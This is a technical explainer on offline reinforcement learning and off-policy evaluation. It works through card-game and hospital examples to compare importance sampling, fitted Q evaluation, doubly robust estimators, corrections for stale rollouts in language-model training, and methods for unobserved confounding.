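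*A Connection between One-Step RL and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues, 2023) helps explain why one-step and multi-step methods sometimes perform alike. Many multi-step methods apply a penalty that lowers their value estimates for actions missing from the records. Under certain assumptions, a penalty of a particular strength makes a multi-step method produce exactly the same policy as a one-step method. A developer who needs a penalty that strong may gain little from the extra rounds.

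*Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) compared one large policy update with several smaller ones. On nine D4RL robot tasks, four smaller updates averaged 79.9 over a middle range of total step sizes, against 41.9 for a single update. With smaller total steps, the averages were much closer, at 69.1 and 66.6. Splitting the update mainly made the method more tolerant of a large total step, and other versions of the method failed on some expert datasets. Choi and colleagues kept each base algorithm's way of learning values and didn't evaluate every new policy afresh, so their result concerns how to move towards high-scoring actions and doesn't show how many rounds of evaluation a problem needs. In the card game, any number of small greedy updates would still lead to a heart if Q^β were held fixed.

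### Problems where one round is enough

In some environments, an agent can act optimally by always choosing the action with the highest value under a random policy, which is the action that would earn the most total reward on average if every later action were random. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) checked this exactly in 155 environments based on Atari games, other video games and grid worlds, and found that it held in 104, about two-thirds. All the environments were deterministic, so an action always had the same result in a given state, and some had shortened episodes to keep the calculations manageable.

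This property also predicted where ordinary reinforcement learning would work. PPO, a widely used algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51. Many standard benchmarks may therefore be easy in a way that hides the difference between the collector's values and the best policy's values.

*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves that one round is always enough to find the best policy under three conditions: each action has a fixed result, different choices never lead to the same state, and the only reward is a fixed amount for success at the end. A language model writing the answer to a maths problem meets these conditions if a program marks the final answer right or wrong.

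A random policy has some chance of success after an action exactly when at least one continuation succeeds. So if any solution exists, the greedy policy always chooses an action from which a solution can still be reached, and it ends at a correct answer. The same holds for any collector that gives every action a probability above zero, even if it isn't uniform.

The three cards game falls outside the theorem because the reward after a first heart depends on chance, and no later choice can make it certain. Suppose instead that a first heart wins exactly when the second card is also a heart. A first heart is still worth 1/2 to a coin-tosser and a first diamond 1/4, so the greedy policy still opens with a heart. But now it plays a second heart and wins every game.

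The theorem also requires exact values, which are impractical to obtain for long answers. Choosing uniformly at random among 50,000 tokens would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. The practical method from He and colleagues starts from a trained language model, teaches it to represent the action values, and samples among high-scoring tokens to keep its answers varied. On three sets of competition maths problems, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way beat existing methods by 8.2 percentage points with one attempt per problem, and by 16.8 points with 256 attempts, of which only one had to be correct. These results support the method but don't test the theorem directly, because the method only approximates a random policy's values.

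When one round isn't enough, a developer can sometimes get the benefit of several without estimating values for actions that never appear in the records. Kostrikov and colleagues do this by replacing the ordinary state value, which is the mean of the values of the collector's next actions, with an expectile. An expectile is a kind of average that gives more weight to high values as τ, a number between 0 and 1, increases. At τ = 0.5 it's the ordinary mean, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches the value of the best action the collector ever took.

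For two equally likely values, 0 and x, the expectile is τx. With τ = 0.9 in the card game, the value after two diamonds is 0.9, and the value after one is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A first heart stays at 0.5 because the method takes an ordinary average over chance payoffs, so lucky payoffs don't inflate its value. The greedy policy now opens with a diamond, whereas before it opened with a heart, based on the same coin-tossers' records.

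## Estimating a new policy's value from another policy's data

The coin-tossers' games contain enough information to show that three diamonds always win, even though coin-tossers seldom play them. Off-policy evaluation tries to extract this kind of information, using only records from a collecting policy β to estimate how well a new policy π would do. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, explain that people need such estimates when trying the new policy would be expensive, risky or unethical. A hospital, for example, would want one before letting a new policy choose treatments.

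An analyst can reweight the recorded episodes to resemble those π would produce, or learn π's values from single recorded steps. Most other methods build on these two ideas. All of them assume that no hidden confounder influenced the records.

### Reweighting whole episodes

Dividing an episode's probability under π by its probability under β cancels the environment's factors, which leaves:

w = ρ₀ × ρ₁ × … × ρ_{H−1}, where ρₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ) / β(aₜ | sₜ)

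Here H is the number of choices in the episode, and ρₜ is the importance weight of one choice. The analyst multiplies each recorded return G by its episode's weight w and averages the results:

V̂ = average of w × G

Statisticians call this importance sampling. It needs no model of the environment, but it does need the probabilities that β gave to its own choices. It also needs overlap, meaning that β has some chance of taking any action that π might take. *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) makes the slightly stronger assumption that β gives every action a nonzero probability. Under these conditions the estimate is unbiased, so its errors average out to zero over many sets of records.

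Suppose an analyst wants to value "always play diamonds" from the coin-tossers' records. The new policy plays each diamond with probability 1 and the coin-tossers play it with probability 1/2, so each diamond doubles a game's weight and any heart reduces it to zero. One game in eight has three diamonds. It carries a weight of 8, and the other seven count for nothing. The mean and variance of a single game's contribution are:

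Mean = 1/8 × 8 × 1 = 1

Variance = 1/8 × 8² − 1² = 7

The mean is correct. With 1,000 games, the standard error is √(7/1,000), or about 0.08. If 140 of those games happened to have three diamonds, the estimated probability of winning would be 1.12.

With H cards, the variance is 2^H − 1. For 20 cards it's over a million, and the analyst would need about 150 million games to bring the standard error down to 0.08. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) is named after this problem.

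A common modification divides by the total weight instead of the number of episodes:

V̂ = Σ(w × G) / Σw

In the card game, this weighted version gives exactly 1 as soon as the records include one game with three diamonds. However, it is biased towards the collector's value when there are few records. For example, a policy that plays a diamond 90% of the time on each turn has a true value of 0.9³ + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.779. With only one recorded game, the weight cancels out and the estimate is that game's payoff, which averages 3/8, the coin-tossers' value. The bias vanishes as records accumulate, and Precup and colleagues note that this version is often faster and more stable in practice.

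### Reweighting each decision

A reward can't depend on choices that come after it, so its weight doesn't need to include them. Precup and colleagues use this fact in their per-decision estimator:

V̂ = average of ρ₀r₀ + γρ₀ρ₁r₁ + γ²ρ₀ρ₁ρ₂r₂ + …

Per-decision weighting is unbiased under the same conditions as before. It does not change the estimated value of three diamonds, because that payoff arrives after the last card. Suppose instead that each diamond earns one point as soon as the player lays it down, so always playing diamonds earns 3 points. The variance per game is then 63 with whole-episode weights and 21 with per-decision weights. With 20 cards, per-decision weights reduce the variance from about 419 million to 6.3 million. This is still far too high, because the last reward is still multiplied by the whole product.

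### Learning the new policy's values

Fitted Q evaluation avoids importance weights. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, proposed it as a way to check whether a policy learned from old data meets safety limits. The analyst breaks the records into single steps, each with a state s, an action a, a reward r and a next state s′. The method then works as follows:

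1. Start with any guess Q₀ for the action values.
2. For every recorded step, calculate the target y = r + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q₀(s′, a′), summing over the possible next actions a′.
3. Fit a new function Q₁ that predicts y from s and a.
4. Repeat with Q₁ in place of Q₀, and so on, until the values settle.
5. Average the final values over the starting states and over π's first choices.

The second step removes the influence of the collector's later behaviour. It takes the reward and next state from the records and the next action from π, regardless of what β did in that state.

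In the card game, with Q₀ = 0, the first round assigns a value of 1 to a third diamond. The second round passes this value back to the second diamond, and the third round passes it back to the first. The steps can come from different games, which makes better use of the records when many games pass through the same states.

The method's estimate is biased unless the state contains everything that matters, the fitted function can represent π's values, and the records include the actions π would take. Jiang and Li point out that an analyst usually can't measure this bias from the data, so a precise-looking estimate may be wrong by an unknown amount.

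### Combining weights with a value model

Jiang and Li's doubly robust estimator starts from a value model and uses importance weights to correct the model's errors. It works backwards through each recorded episode:

Dₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ(rₜ + γDₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ))

Here Q̂ is the estimated action value, V̂ is its average over π's choices, and D is zero after the last step. The final estimate is the average of D₀ over all episodes. The term in brackets compares what happened with what the model predicted. If the model always predicts zero, the formula reduces to the per-decision estimator.

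Suppose a model gives every diamond a value of 0.8 when the true value is 1. A game with three diamonds then has D₀ = 2.4, and every other game has D₀ = 0.8. The mean is still 1, because 1/8 × 2.4 + 7/8 × 0.8 = 1. But the variance falls from 7 to 0.28, and the standard error with 1,000 games falls from 0.08 to 0.017.

If the analyst knows β's probabilities, the estimate is unbiased even when the model is wrong. If the analyst has to estimate those probabilities too, the bias disappears with enough data as long as either the probabilities or the value model is right, which is why the method is called "doubly robust". Both guarantees require the analyst to fit the model on different episodes from those used for the correction. Jiang and Li therefore split the records into two halves, fit a model on each half, use it to evaluate the new policy on the other half, and average the results. The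 new policy must also be chosen without using the episodes in the correction, since records tend to overstate the value of a policy chosen because it looked good on them.

### Reweighting visits to states

Liu and colleagues avoid the long product of weights by asking how often each policy visits a state, not how probable each whole history is. Their method is for processes that continue indefinitely. Let d_π(s) and d_β(s) be the shares of time that the two policies spend in state s. The new policy's average reward is then:

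R_π = E_β[(d_π(s) / d_β(s)) × (π(a | s) / β(a | s)) × r]

This has one ratio for the state and one for the action, however long the episode is. In one of their examples, an agent moves around a circle, and the two policies prefer opposite directions equally strongly. The product of action weights varies more as the episode gets longer. But both policies spend the same time at every point on the circle, so the state ratio is always 1.

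The game with one point per diamond works similarly. The rewards don't depend on earlier cards, so the state can be just the turn number, and every player reaches every turn. Each diamond then gets a weight of 2 and each heart a weight of 0.

| Variance per game, one point for each diamond | 3 cards | 20 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-episode weights | 63 | 419 million |
| Per-decision weights | 21 | 6.3 million |
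| State and action weights | 3 | 20 |

In most problems, the analyst doesn't know the state ratio and has to learn it. Liu and colleagues use the fact that visits must balance, because an agent can only be in a state if it arrived from somewhere. If w(s) is the state ratio, then for every state s′:

w(s′) = average of w(s) × π(a | s) / β(a | s) over the recorded steps that led to s′

The method searches for the function w that comes closest to satisfying this condition, as measured by a set of test functions. It assumes that β visits every state and that π has a single long-run pattern of visits. It also needs a rich enough set of test functions to rule out a wrong w. Any remaining error in w biases the estimate. In a simulated taxi problem with 2,000 states, the method was nearly as accurate as running the new policy, and it did better with longer episodes. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction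 in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) adds a value model, so that the estimate can be accurate if either the value model or the state ratio is accurate.

State weights only help when different histories lead to the same state. In the original card game, the payoff depends on all the cards, so the state has to include them. The new policy always reaches "two diamonds" and a coin-tossing policy reaches it a quarter of the time, so the state ratio is 4. Multiplying by 2 for the third diamond gives 8 again. The same problem arises with language models, because two different texts are never the same state.

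### Where the errors come from

Errors in the weights and errors in the value model affect different methods. The table gives the average estimate of the value of "always play diamonds" from unlimited records of coin-tossers. The true value is 1, and the value model is exact unless otherwise noted.

| Problem | Whole-episode weights | Fitted Q evaluation | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst caps weights at 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
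| The analyst thinks the collectors play diamonds 60% of the time | 0.58 | 1 | 1 |
| The value model sees only the turn number | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Wrong probabilities and a turn-number model | 0.58 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| No collector ever plays a third diamond | 0 | The model's guess | The model's guess |

Capping large weights can still help when data are scarce. In this example, a cap of 4 reduces the variance from 7 to 1.75 but adds a bias of 0.5, so it gives a lower mean squared error only with fewer than 21 games. Unlike the bias from dividing by the total weight, this bias doesn't shrink as records accumulate.

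The turn-number model is wrong because it averages over games with different earlier cards. Half of the games that end in a diamond are wins, so the model assigns a third diamond a value of 1/2 and passes this value back to the first card. Whole-episode weights are unaffected because they don't use a value model.

Without overlap, no method can recover the new policy's value from the records alone. A value model has to extrapolate to actions that are absent from its training data. Importance weighting gives every game a weight of zero, so the calculated standard error is also zero, which makes the wrong estimate look certain.

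Weak overlap is nearly as bad. When the data comes from the earlier collectors who play diamonds on only 10% of turns, a game with three diamonds gets a weight of 1,000. An estimate from 1,000 games is about as likely to be 0 as 1, and it has an 18% chance of being 2.

These problems get worse when there are many possible actions. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) studies systems such as online recommenders, which may choose from millions of items. Most items rarely or never appear in the records for a given kind of user, so value models extrapolate and importance weights vary enormously.

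### A limit on unbiased estimates

Better methods can't remove all of this variance. Jiang and Li prove a lower limit for problems in which the whole history might matter and the only reward comes at the end. For any unbiased estimator, the variance per episode is at least:

Σₜ E[(ρ₀ × … × ρₜ₋₁)² × Var(V^π(sₜ))]

The variance inside the sum measures how much π's expected return at step t varies by chance, given everything that happened before. The last term accounts for randomness in the final payoff. In the card game, no randomness remains once a player commits to three diamonds, so the limit is zero, and a doubly robust estimate with a perfect model reaches it.

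Suppose instead that three diamonds win only half the time. The payoff then has a variance of 1/4, and the limit is 1/8 × 8² × 1/4 = 2 per game. With 20 cards, the limit is 262,144, because only about one game in a million shows what happens after 20 diamonds.

An analyst can get below this limit by accepting some bias or making assumptions. For example, treating different histories as the same state lets the analyst use more of the records, but the estimate's accuracy then depends on how well that assumption holds.

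### Which methods work best in practice

Jiang and Li tested their estimator on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car must build momentum to climb a hill. The collector acted at random for up to 100 steps per episode, and they evaluated four new policies. When the records were split well between the value model and the correction, the doubly robust estimate beat both per-decision importance weighting and its weighted version for every policy. In a sailing problem, weighted importance sampling did as well as the doubly robust estimate for two of the four policies.

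They also used the estimates to decide whether to replace the random policy with a candidate. The candidate's estimated value had to be higher even after they subtracted a margin for uncertainty. Doubly robust estimates led to much larger improvements than importance weighting alone, which was too noisy for a policy very different from the one that collected the data to pass this test.

Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, ran a much broader comparison. They tested 33 methods in eight environments, including Mountain Car, grid worlds and an Atari driving game, with episodes of 2 to 1,000 steps. They varied the amount of data and the difference between the two policies, repeated each experiment ten times, and ran each new policy 10,000 times to find its true value. They then counted how often each method came within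 10% of the best one. The leading methods were:

| Method | How often it was near the top |
|---|---|
| MAGIC with fitted Q evaluation | 30.0% |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 23.7% |
| State-visit weights | 19.0% |
| MAGIC with Q(λ) | 17.3% |
| Q(λ) | 15.0% |
| Weighted per-decision importance sampling | 4.7% |

The hybrid method MAGIC uses importance weights for part of an episode and a value model for the rest. Q(λ) is related to fitted Q evaluation but looks several steps ahead. Every method was near the top less than a third of the time, and Voloshin and colleagues conclude that none is clearly best.

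Their results follow the pattern in the card examples. When they hid part of the state, hybrid methods did much better than value models alone. When they had to estimate the collector's probabilities and the estimates were poor, simple value models beat the methods that used importance weights. Long episodes hurt every method, especially those that used weights. When the two policies differed greatly and data were scarce, value models did better.

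But a more accurate estimate doesn't always lead to a better policy. Aouali argues that with very many actions, the harder problem is finding the policy with the highest estimated value, because standard training gets stuck. In tests with up to a million actions, simpler objectives that were easier to optimize consistently beat more sophisticated estimators. These were one-step problems, so they didn't involve long products of weights.

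### Slightly stale data in language-model training

Reinforcement learning for language models seems to avoid these problems, because the model in training writes its own answers. In practice, the answers often come from a slightly different policy. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, describe three reasons:

- Developers generate answers with one piece of software and train with another. Differences in rounding and calculation give the same token different probabilities, even when the model's parameters are identical.
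- Developers generate a large batch of answers and divide it among several updates. By the last update, the model has already changed.
- Some systems keep generating while training continues, so answers may come from a version several updates old.

Models are trained on answers from earlier versions of the policy largely to save time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which generating answers took from about 70% to over 90% of the time in each training step. Waiting for fresh answers after every update would leave expensive hardware idle.

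Even a tiny mismatch per token can matter over a long answer. Suppose each token's importance weight is either 0.99 or 1.01, with equal probability. The weight of a whole answer of T tokens then has a variance of 1.0001^T − 1, which is about 0.1 for 1,000 tokens, 1.7 for 10,000 and 19 for 30,000. By a common rule of thumb, when the variance is 19, a batch of 20 answers is only as informative as one answer sampled from the new policy.

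Li (2025), in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, sets out the corrections available in verl, a software library for this kind of training. They trade bias against variance in different ways:

| Correction | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the weights of all tokens | None | Can grow exponentially with length |
| Multiply them, then cap the result | Some, from the cap | Limited by the cap |
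| Give each token only its own capped weight | Up to the square of the length times the largest mismatch per token | Low |
| Discard answers with a large mismatch | Changes which answers the model learns from | Avoids extreme weights but leaves fewer answers |

The card game shows why a token's own weight isn't enough. If an analyst weights each game only by its third card, the estimate for "always play diamonds" is 1/2, which is the value of tossing coins for the first two cards and then playing a diamond. Similarly, a single token's weight corrects for the choice of that token, but the text before it still comes from the older model. In training, so does the rest of the answer, which determines the reward.

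Discarding answers can introduce a bias against long ones. Suppose a developer keeps only answers whose total weight is between 0.5 and 2. With the 1% mismatch above, almost every 100-token answer passes, but more than half of the 10,000-token answers fail. Li therefore suggests using the geometric mean of the token weights, which doesn't drift away from 1 just because an answer is longer.

All of these corrections need the probabilities that the generating software used. Li describes the common mistake of recalculating them with the training software. If the parameters are the same, the weights are then exactly 1 and the mismatch goes unnoticed. Agents that use tools can have a similar problem. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *RTPO* that an agent may act on a shortened or summarized history, while the training software calculates probabilities from the full one. The resulting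 weights are wrong, and the error tends to grow in later turns as the agent drops more of the history.

Jin and colleagues measured the effect on competition maths problems, using a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Such a model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, so a small numerical difference can change which ones it uses. They reported the best accuracy reached during training:

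| Training method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One update per batch, no correction | 77.7% | 65.2% |
| One update per batch, capped token weights | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| One update per batch, capped weights and filtering | 78.5% | 72.4% |
| Four updates per batch, no correction | 62.2% | 50.8% |

Without correction, dividing each batch among four updates reduced accuracy by about 15 points. The filtering method discards the 8% of answers for which the generating and training software differed most in the mix of subnetworks they used. With one update per batch, adding this filter to capped weights helped little on these two tests. It raised average accuracy by 5.5 points when generation and training ran at the same time, which made the answers older.

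Another approach avoids importance weights altogether. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, start from the usual goal of maximizing reward while staying close to a fixed reference model. For a prompt x and an answer y, the best policy satisfies:

log π(y | x) = log π_ref(y | x) + r(x, y) / λ − log Z(x)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Cheng and colleagues train the model to match the right-hand side for every stored answer. That target doesn't depend on where the answer came from, so they can mix old answers, new answers and worked examples from other models.

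The policy that collected the data still matters because it determines which answers are stored and how often the model trains on each kind. A model that can't match every target will fit the common kinds best. Estimating Z from 24 sample answers per prompt also adds a small bias. In the paper's tests with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, keeping older answers raised average accuracy on four sets of maths problems by 1.87 percentage points compared with discarding them.

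## Data whose collector knew something the record omits

These evaluation methods all assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the collector's choices and the outcomes. Medical records rarely contain all of it. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019) point out in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* that doctors base decisions partly on looking at patients and talking to them, and that what they learn this way usually doesn't reach the electronic record.

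Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a severe form of a disease and half have a mild form. Treatment helps both groups. It raises survival from 20% to 40% in severe cases and from 80% to 90% in mild ones. The doctors can tell the two forms apart, and they treat 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones, but they don't write down which form a patient has. Among 1,000 patients, the results are:

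| | Treated | Survived | Untreated | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 450 | 180 | 50 | 10 |
| Mild | 50 | 45 | 450 | 360 |
| All patients | 500 | 225 (45%) | 500 | 370 (74%) |

The record contains only the bottom row, in which treated patients survive far less often than untreated ones. But treating everyone would save 65% of patients, and treating no one would save 50%. The treated patients did worse because nine in ten of them were severely ill:

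P(survive | treated) = 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.45

P(survive | do(treat)) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65

*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, in which doctors prescribe aggressive treatment when they sense a serious underlying condition. The treatment is then associated with bad outcomes even if it helps.

### Why more records don't help

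An analyst who wants to evaluate "treat everyone" sees that the doctors treated half of all patients. Each treated patient therefore gets an importance weight of 1/0.5 = 2, each untreated patient gets 0, and the estimate is 0.5 × 2 × 0.45 = 0.45. With a million patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from 44.8% to 45.2%, but the true value is still 65%.

The correct weights, 1/0.9 for a severely ill treated patient and 1/0.1 for a mildly ill one, would give 65%, but the analyst can't use them without knowing who was severely ill. A value model fitted to the record also gives 45%, and so does a doubly robust estimate, because its weights and its value model are both wrong.

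This problem is separate from those in the previous section. The patients face only one decision, so there is no long product of weights, and the records include plenty of patients with and without treatment. But at a second hospital, doctors could assign treatment by tossing a coin, and treatment could really lower survival from 74% to 45%. That hospital would produce exactly the same record, so no calculation on the record alone can tell the two hospitals apart.

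### A confounded advantage as a reward

A developer might use this record to train a new policy. Average survival under the doctors is 59.5%, so the recorded advantage is −0.145 for treating and +0.145 for not treating. A policy that maximizes these scores treats no one, and 50% of patients survive, fewer than under the doctors.

In the earlier card game, the collector's advantages added up to the right ranking even though the collector played badly. The reason that this shaping guarantee doesn't protect the learner here is an inference from the theorem and the medical example, not a published finding. The guarantee needs the average reward and next state that follow when the new policy takes the action itself. A confounded record gives a different average:

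recorded advantage = E[r + γV(s′) | s, do(a)] − V(s) + error(s, a)

The part before the error is a shaped reward, which leaves the best policy unchanged for any function V. The error is 0.45 − 0.65 = −0.20 for treating and 0.74 − 0.50 = +0.24 for not treating. With a single decision, a potential would shift both scores by the same amount, but these errors shift them in opposite directions. The difference between the errors, 0.44, is larger than the real benefit of treatment, 0.15.

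Confounded values are safer if the developer uses them only as a potential and lets the new policy collect real rewards. Subtracting 0.595 from the true survival rates leaves +0.055 for treating and −0.095 for not treating, which correctly ranks treating higher. A misleading potential can still slow learning. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) gives the example of a robot learning to walk down a hallway, where the step size it needs to stay balanced is hidden. The best policy's values are 5.0 when the robot is unsteady and 5.5 when it is steady, so as a potential they give a bonus of 0.5 for regaining balance. Values computed from a skilled demonstrator's records are 10 in both states, which gives no bonus. Values from a clumsy demonstrator's records are −23 when unsteady and −42 when steady, so the robot loses 19 points for regaining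 its balance.

### Limiting how much the collector could have known

One response is to assume a limit on how strongly the hidden variable influenced the collector, and then calculate the best and worst results that fit the record. This is sensitivity analysis. In the marginal sensitivity model, a parameter Γ (gamma) of at least 1 sets the limit:

1/Γ ≤ (odds of the action given s and u) / (odds of the action given s) ≤ Γ

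The odds of an action are its probability divided by the probability of not taking it. When Γ = 1, the hidden variable had no influence. In the medical example, the recorded odds of treatment are 1 to 1, but the true odds are 9 to 1 for severe patients and 1 to 9 for mild ones, so Γ is 9.

With Γ = 9, each treated patient's correct weight is somewhere between 1.11 and 10, and these weights must still average 2. To find the lowest possible survival for "treat everyone", the analyst gives the survivors the smallest weight and the patients who died the rest. The result is 0.5 × 0.45 × 1.11 = 25%. Doing the opposite gives the highest possible survival, 69%. The same method gives these bounds for other values of Γ:

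| Assumed Γ | Treat everyone (true value 65%) | Treat no one (true value 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 74% |
| 2 | 34–59% | 61–81% |
| 3 | 30–63% | 49–83% |
| 9 | 25–69% | 41–86% |
| No limit | 22.5–72.5% | 37–87% |

If the analyst assumes Γ = 2, the two ranges don't overlap, so withholding treatment looks better even in the worst case, but neither range contains the true value. The ranges start to overlap when Γ is about 2.1. At the correct value of 9, both contain the true values, but they no longer show which policy is better.

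The analyst can't learn Γ from the record, because Γ describes a variable that isn't in it. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, suggest leaving out each recorded variable in turn and measuring how much the estimated odds of treatment change. The analyst then assumes that the hidden variable matters about as much as the recorded ones. This is a sensible starting point, but the assumption could easily fail in the medical example, because severity may influence the doctors far more than age or blood pressure does.

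### One confounded decision or many

Hidden information does more damage when it affects a series of decisions. Namkoong and colleagues show this with a simple example. A fair coin toss decides the final outcome, 1 or 0, and the actions have no effect on it. The collector sees the result and is slightly more likely to choose action 1 when the outcome will be 1, and action 0 when it will be 0.

Their Γ compares the odds of an action under two values of the hidden variable, not with the average in the record. (By this definition, the medical example has Γ = 81.) With Γ = 2, the collector picks action 1 with probability 59% when the coin shows 1 and 41% when it shows 0. The true value of "always choose action 1" is 50%. With unlimited records, off-policy evaluation gives:

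Γ^(T/2) / (1 + Γ^(T/2))

where T is the number of decisions. This is 59% for one decision, 85% for five and 97% for ten. Observing the collector choose action 1 ten times in a row is strong evidence about the coin, and the estimate credits the actions with the result.

Namkoong and colleagues therefore focus on cases where hidden information affects only one known decision. In an emergency department, for example, an undiagnosed heart condition might delay the first dose of antibiotics, while later treatment follows standard rules based on recorded measurements. Dividing every positive return by Γ and multiplying every negative one by Γ gives a simple lower bound. Their method gives a tighter bound by fitting a model that penalizes overestimates Γ times as heavily as underestimates. The fitted value is an expectile, the kind of average that Kostrikov and colleagues use to favour high values,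 but here it favours low ones.

They tested the method on a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simulator has 1,440 states and eight treatment combinations. An episode lasts up to five steps, with a reward of +1 if the patient leaves hospital and −1 if the patient dies. They compared a policy that gives antibiotics at the start with one that doesn't. Both policies act optimally after that. Giving antibiotics was better, but in the simulated records, patients who were going to do well anyway were also more likely to get them.

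With Γ = 2, standard evaluation overstated the benefit of antibiotics. The tighter bounds still showed that antibiotics were better, while the simple bounds were too wide to show it. The researchers then generated records with Γ = 5 and increased the Γ assumed in the analysis until the bounds for the two policies met. The simple bounds met at 1.75 and the tighter bounds at 5.6, so only the tighter bounds supported the right choice at the true level of confounding.

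A second simulation drew on a real randomized trial of children with autism who spoke very little, and measured how often they spoke. One policy used a speech-generating device throughout. The other started with language therapy and added the device after 12 weeks for children who were responding slowly. In the simulated records, clinicians gave the device at week 12 to the children they expected it to help, but didn't record their reasons.

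| Setting | Standard evaluation | Tighter lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the device later is truly worse, Γ = 2 | Wrongly favours it | Shows that confounding could explain its apparent advantage |
| Adding the device later is truly better, Γ = 2 | Favours it but overestimates the outcome | Supports it up to an assumed Γ of 4.2 |

When the researchers generated records with no confounding, the tighter bound supported the better policy up to an assumed Γ of 2.78, compared with 1.32 for the simple bound.

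These tests are favourable because the researchers built the simulations and so knew which decision was confounded. They report that estimation becomes difficult beyond about ten steps, and that even two to five confounded decisions would need a different method.

### Processes that continue indefinitely

Bounding each decision separately gives a range that soon becomes too wide to be useful as decisions accumulate. If the recorded odds are even at every decision and Γ = 2, the correct weight for each decision could be anything from 1.5 to 3. Over 20 decisions, the largest possible product of weights is about a million times the smallest.

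*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) avoids this product by using the state ratio w(s), as Liu and colleagues do for unconfounded data. The ratio must satisfy the same balance condition as before, except that the collector's probability of an action, β(a | s, u), now depends on the hidden variable u. This probability is unknown, but Γ limits its range. For any proposed w, a linear program can check whether any probabilities in this range satisfy the condition. Kallus and Zhou then search for the ratios that give the highest and lowest average reward. This search is hard, so they use an approximate method for all but small problems.

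The approach requires that past actions don't influence the hidden variable. A patient's income or attitude to risk would qualify, as would new private information that arrives independently at each step. The requirement rules out an unrecorded illness that earlier treatment had improved or worsened. Kallus and Zhou consider the restriction necessary because without it the bounds might have to be "infinitely conservative" in an endless process.

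In one test, a hidden variable changed the collector's probability of an action from 1/4 to 3/4, although the choices looked evenly random in the records. With Γ = 3, which matches the collector's behaviour, the bounds contained the true average reward of 1.5 in every version of the environment tested.

### Proxies for the hidden variable

Records sometimes contain clues about what the collector knew. Suppose they include two symptoms, each present in 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. Adjusting for one symptom in the usual way helps only a little. The estimated survival rates become 48% for treating everyone and 70% for treating no one, so treating no one still wrongly looks better.

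Proxy methods use one symptom to correct for the other's inaccuracy. Among treated patients with the second symptom, 78.4% also have the first and 41.4% survive. Among those without it, 61.5% have the first and 55.4% survive. The analyst looks for two numbers, h₁ for patients with the first symptom and h₀ for those without it, that explain both survival rates:

0.784h₁ + 0.216h₀ = 0.414

0.615h₁ + 0.385h₀ = 0.554

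The solution is about h₁ = 0.23 and h₀ = 1.07. Half of all patients have the first symptom, so the estimate for treating everyone is the average of h₁ and h₀, which is 65%. The same calculation for untreated patients gives 50%. Both estimates are correct, even though nobody recorded severity.

In a sequence of decisions, earlier and later observations can serve as the proxies. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) uses this kind of method to recover expected rewards from recorded states, actions and rewards. It combines the method with a model of how states change, so that a developer can plan with the result.

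The proxies must carry enough information about the hidden variable. If the disease had three forms with different survival rates, two yes-or-no symptoms generally wouldn't be enough, and the analyst couldn't tell from the record how many forms there were. The first symptom must also be unaffected by treatment, the second must not affect survival except through severity and treatment, and the two must be unrelated among patients with the same severity. *An Instrumental Variable Approach to Confounded Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) adds that proxy methods for partially observed processes usually require the collector to have acted only on the hidden state, so they don't apply if the collector also used the recorded observation.

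### Instrumental variables

An instrumental variable is something that changes the action but has no other connection with the outcome. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives the example of airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise during holidays, so a learner might conclude that higher prices increase sales. Fuel costs also change prices, but they don't affect how many people want to fly. Comparing sales when fuel is cheap with sales when it is expensive therefore isolates the effect of price.

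In the hospital, suppose an extra treatment room opens on a random half of days. Doctors then treat 95% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. On other days they treat 85% of severe cases and no mild ones. The record shows:

| | Treated | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Room open | 57.5% | 60.5% |
| Room closed | 42.5% | 58.5% |

Treating another 15% of the patients raises survival by 2 percentage points, so the estimated benefit of treatment is 2/15, or about 13 points. In the raw record, treatment appears to lower survival by 29 points. The true average benefit is 15 points.

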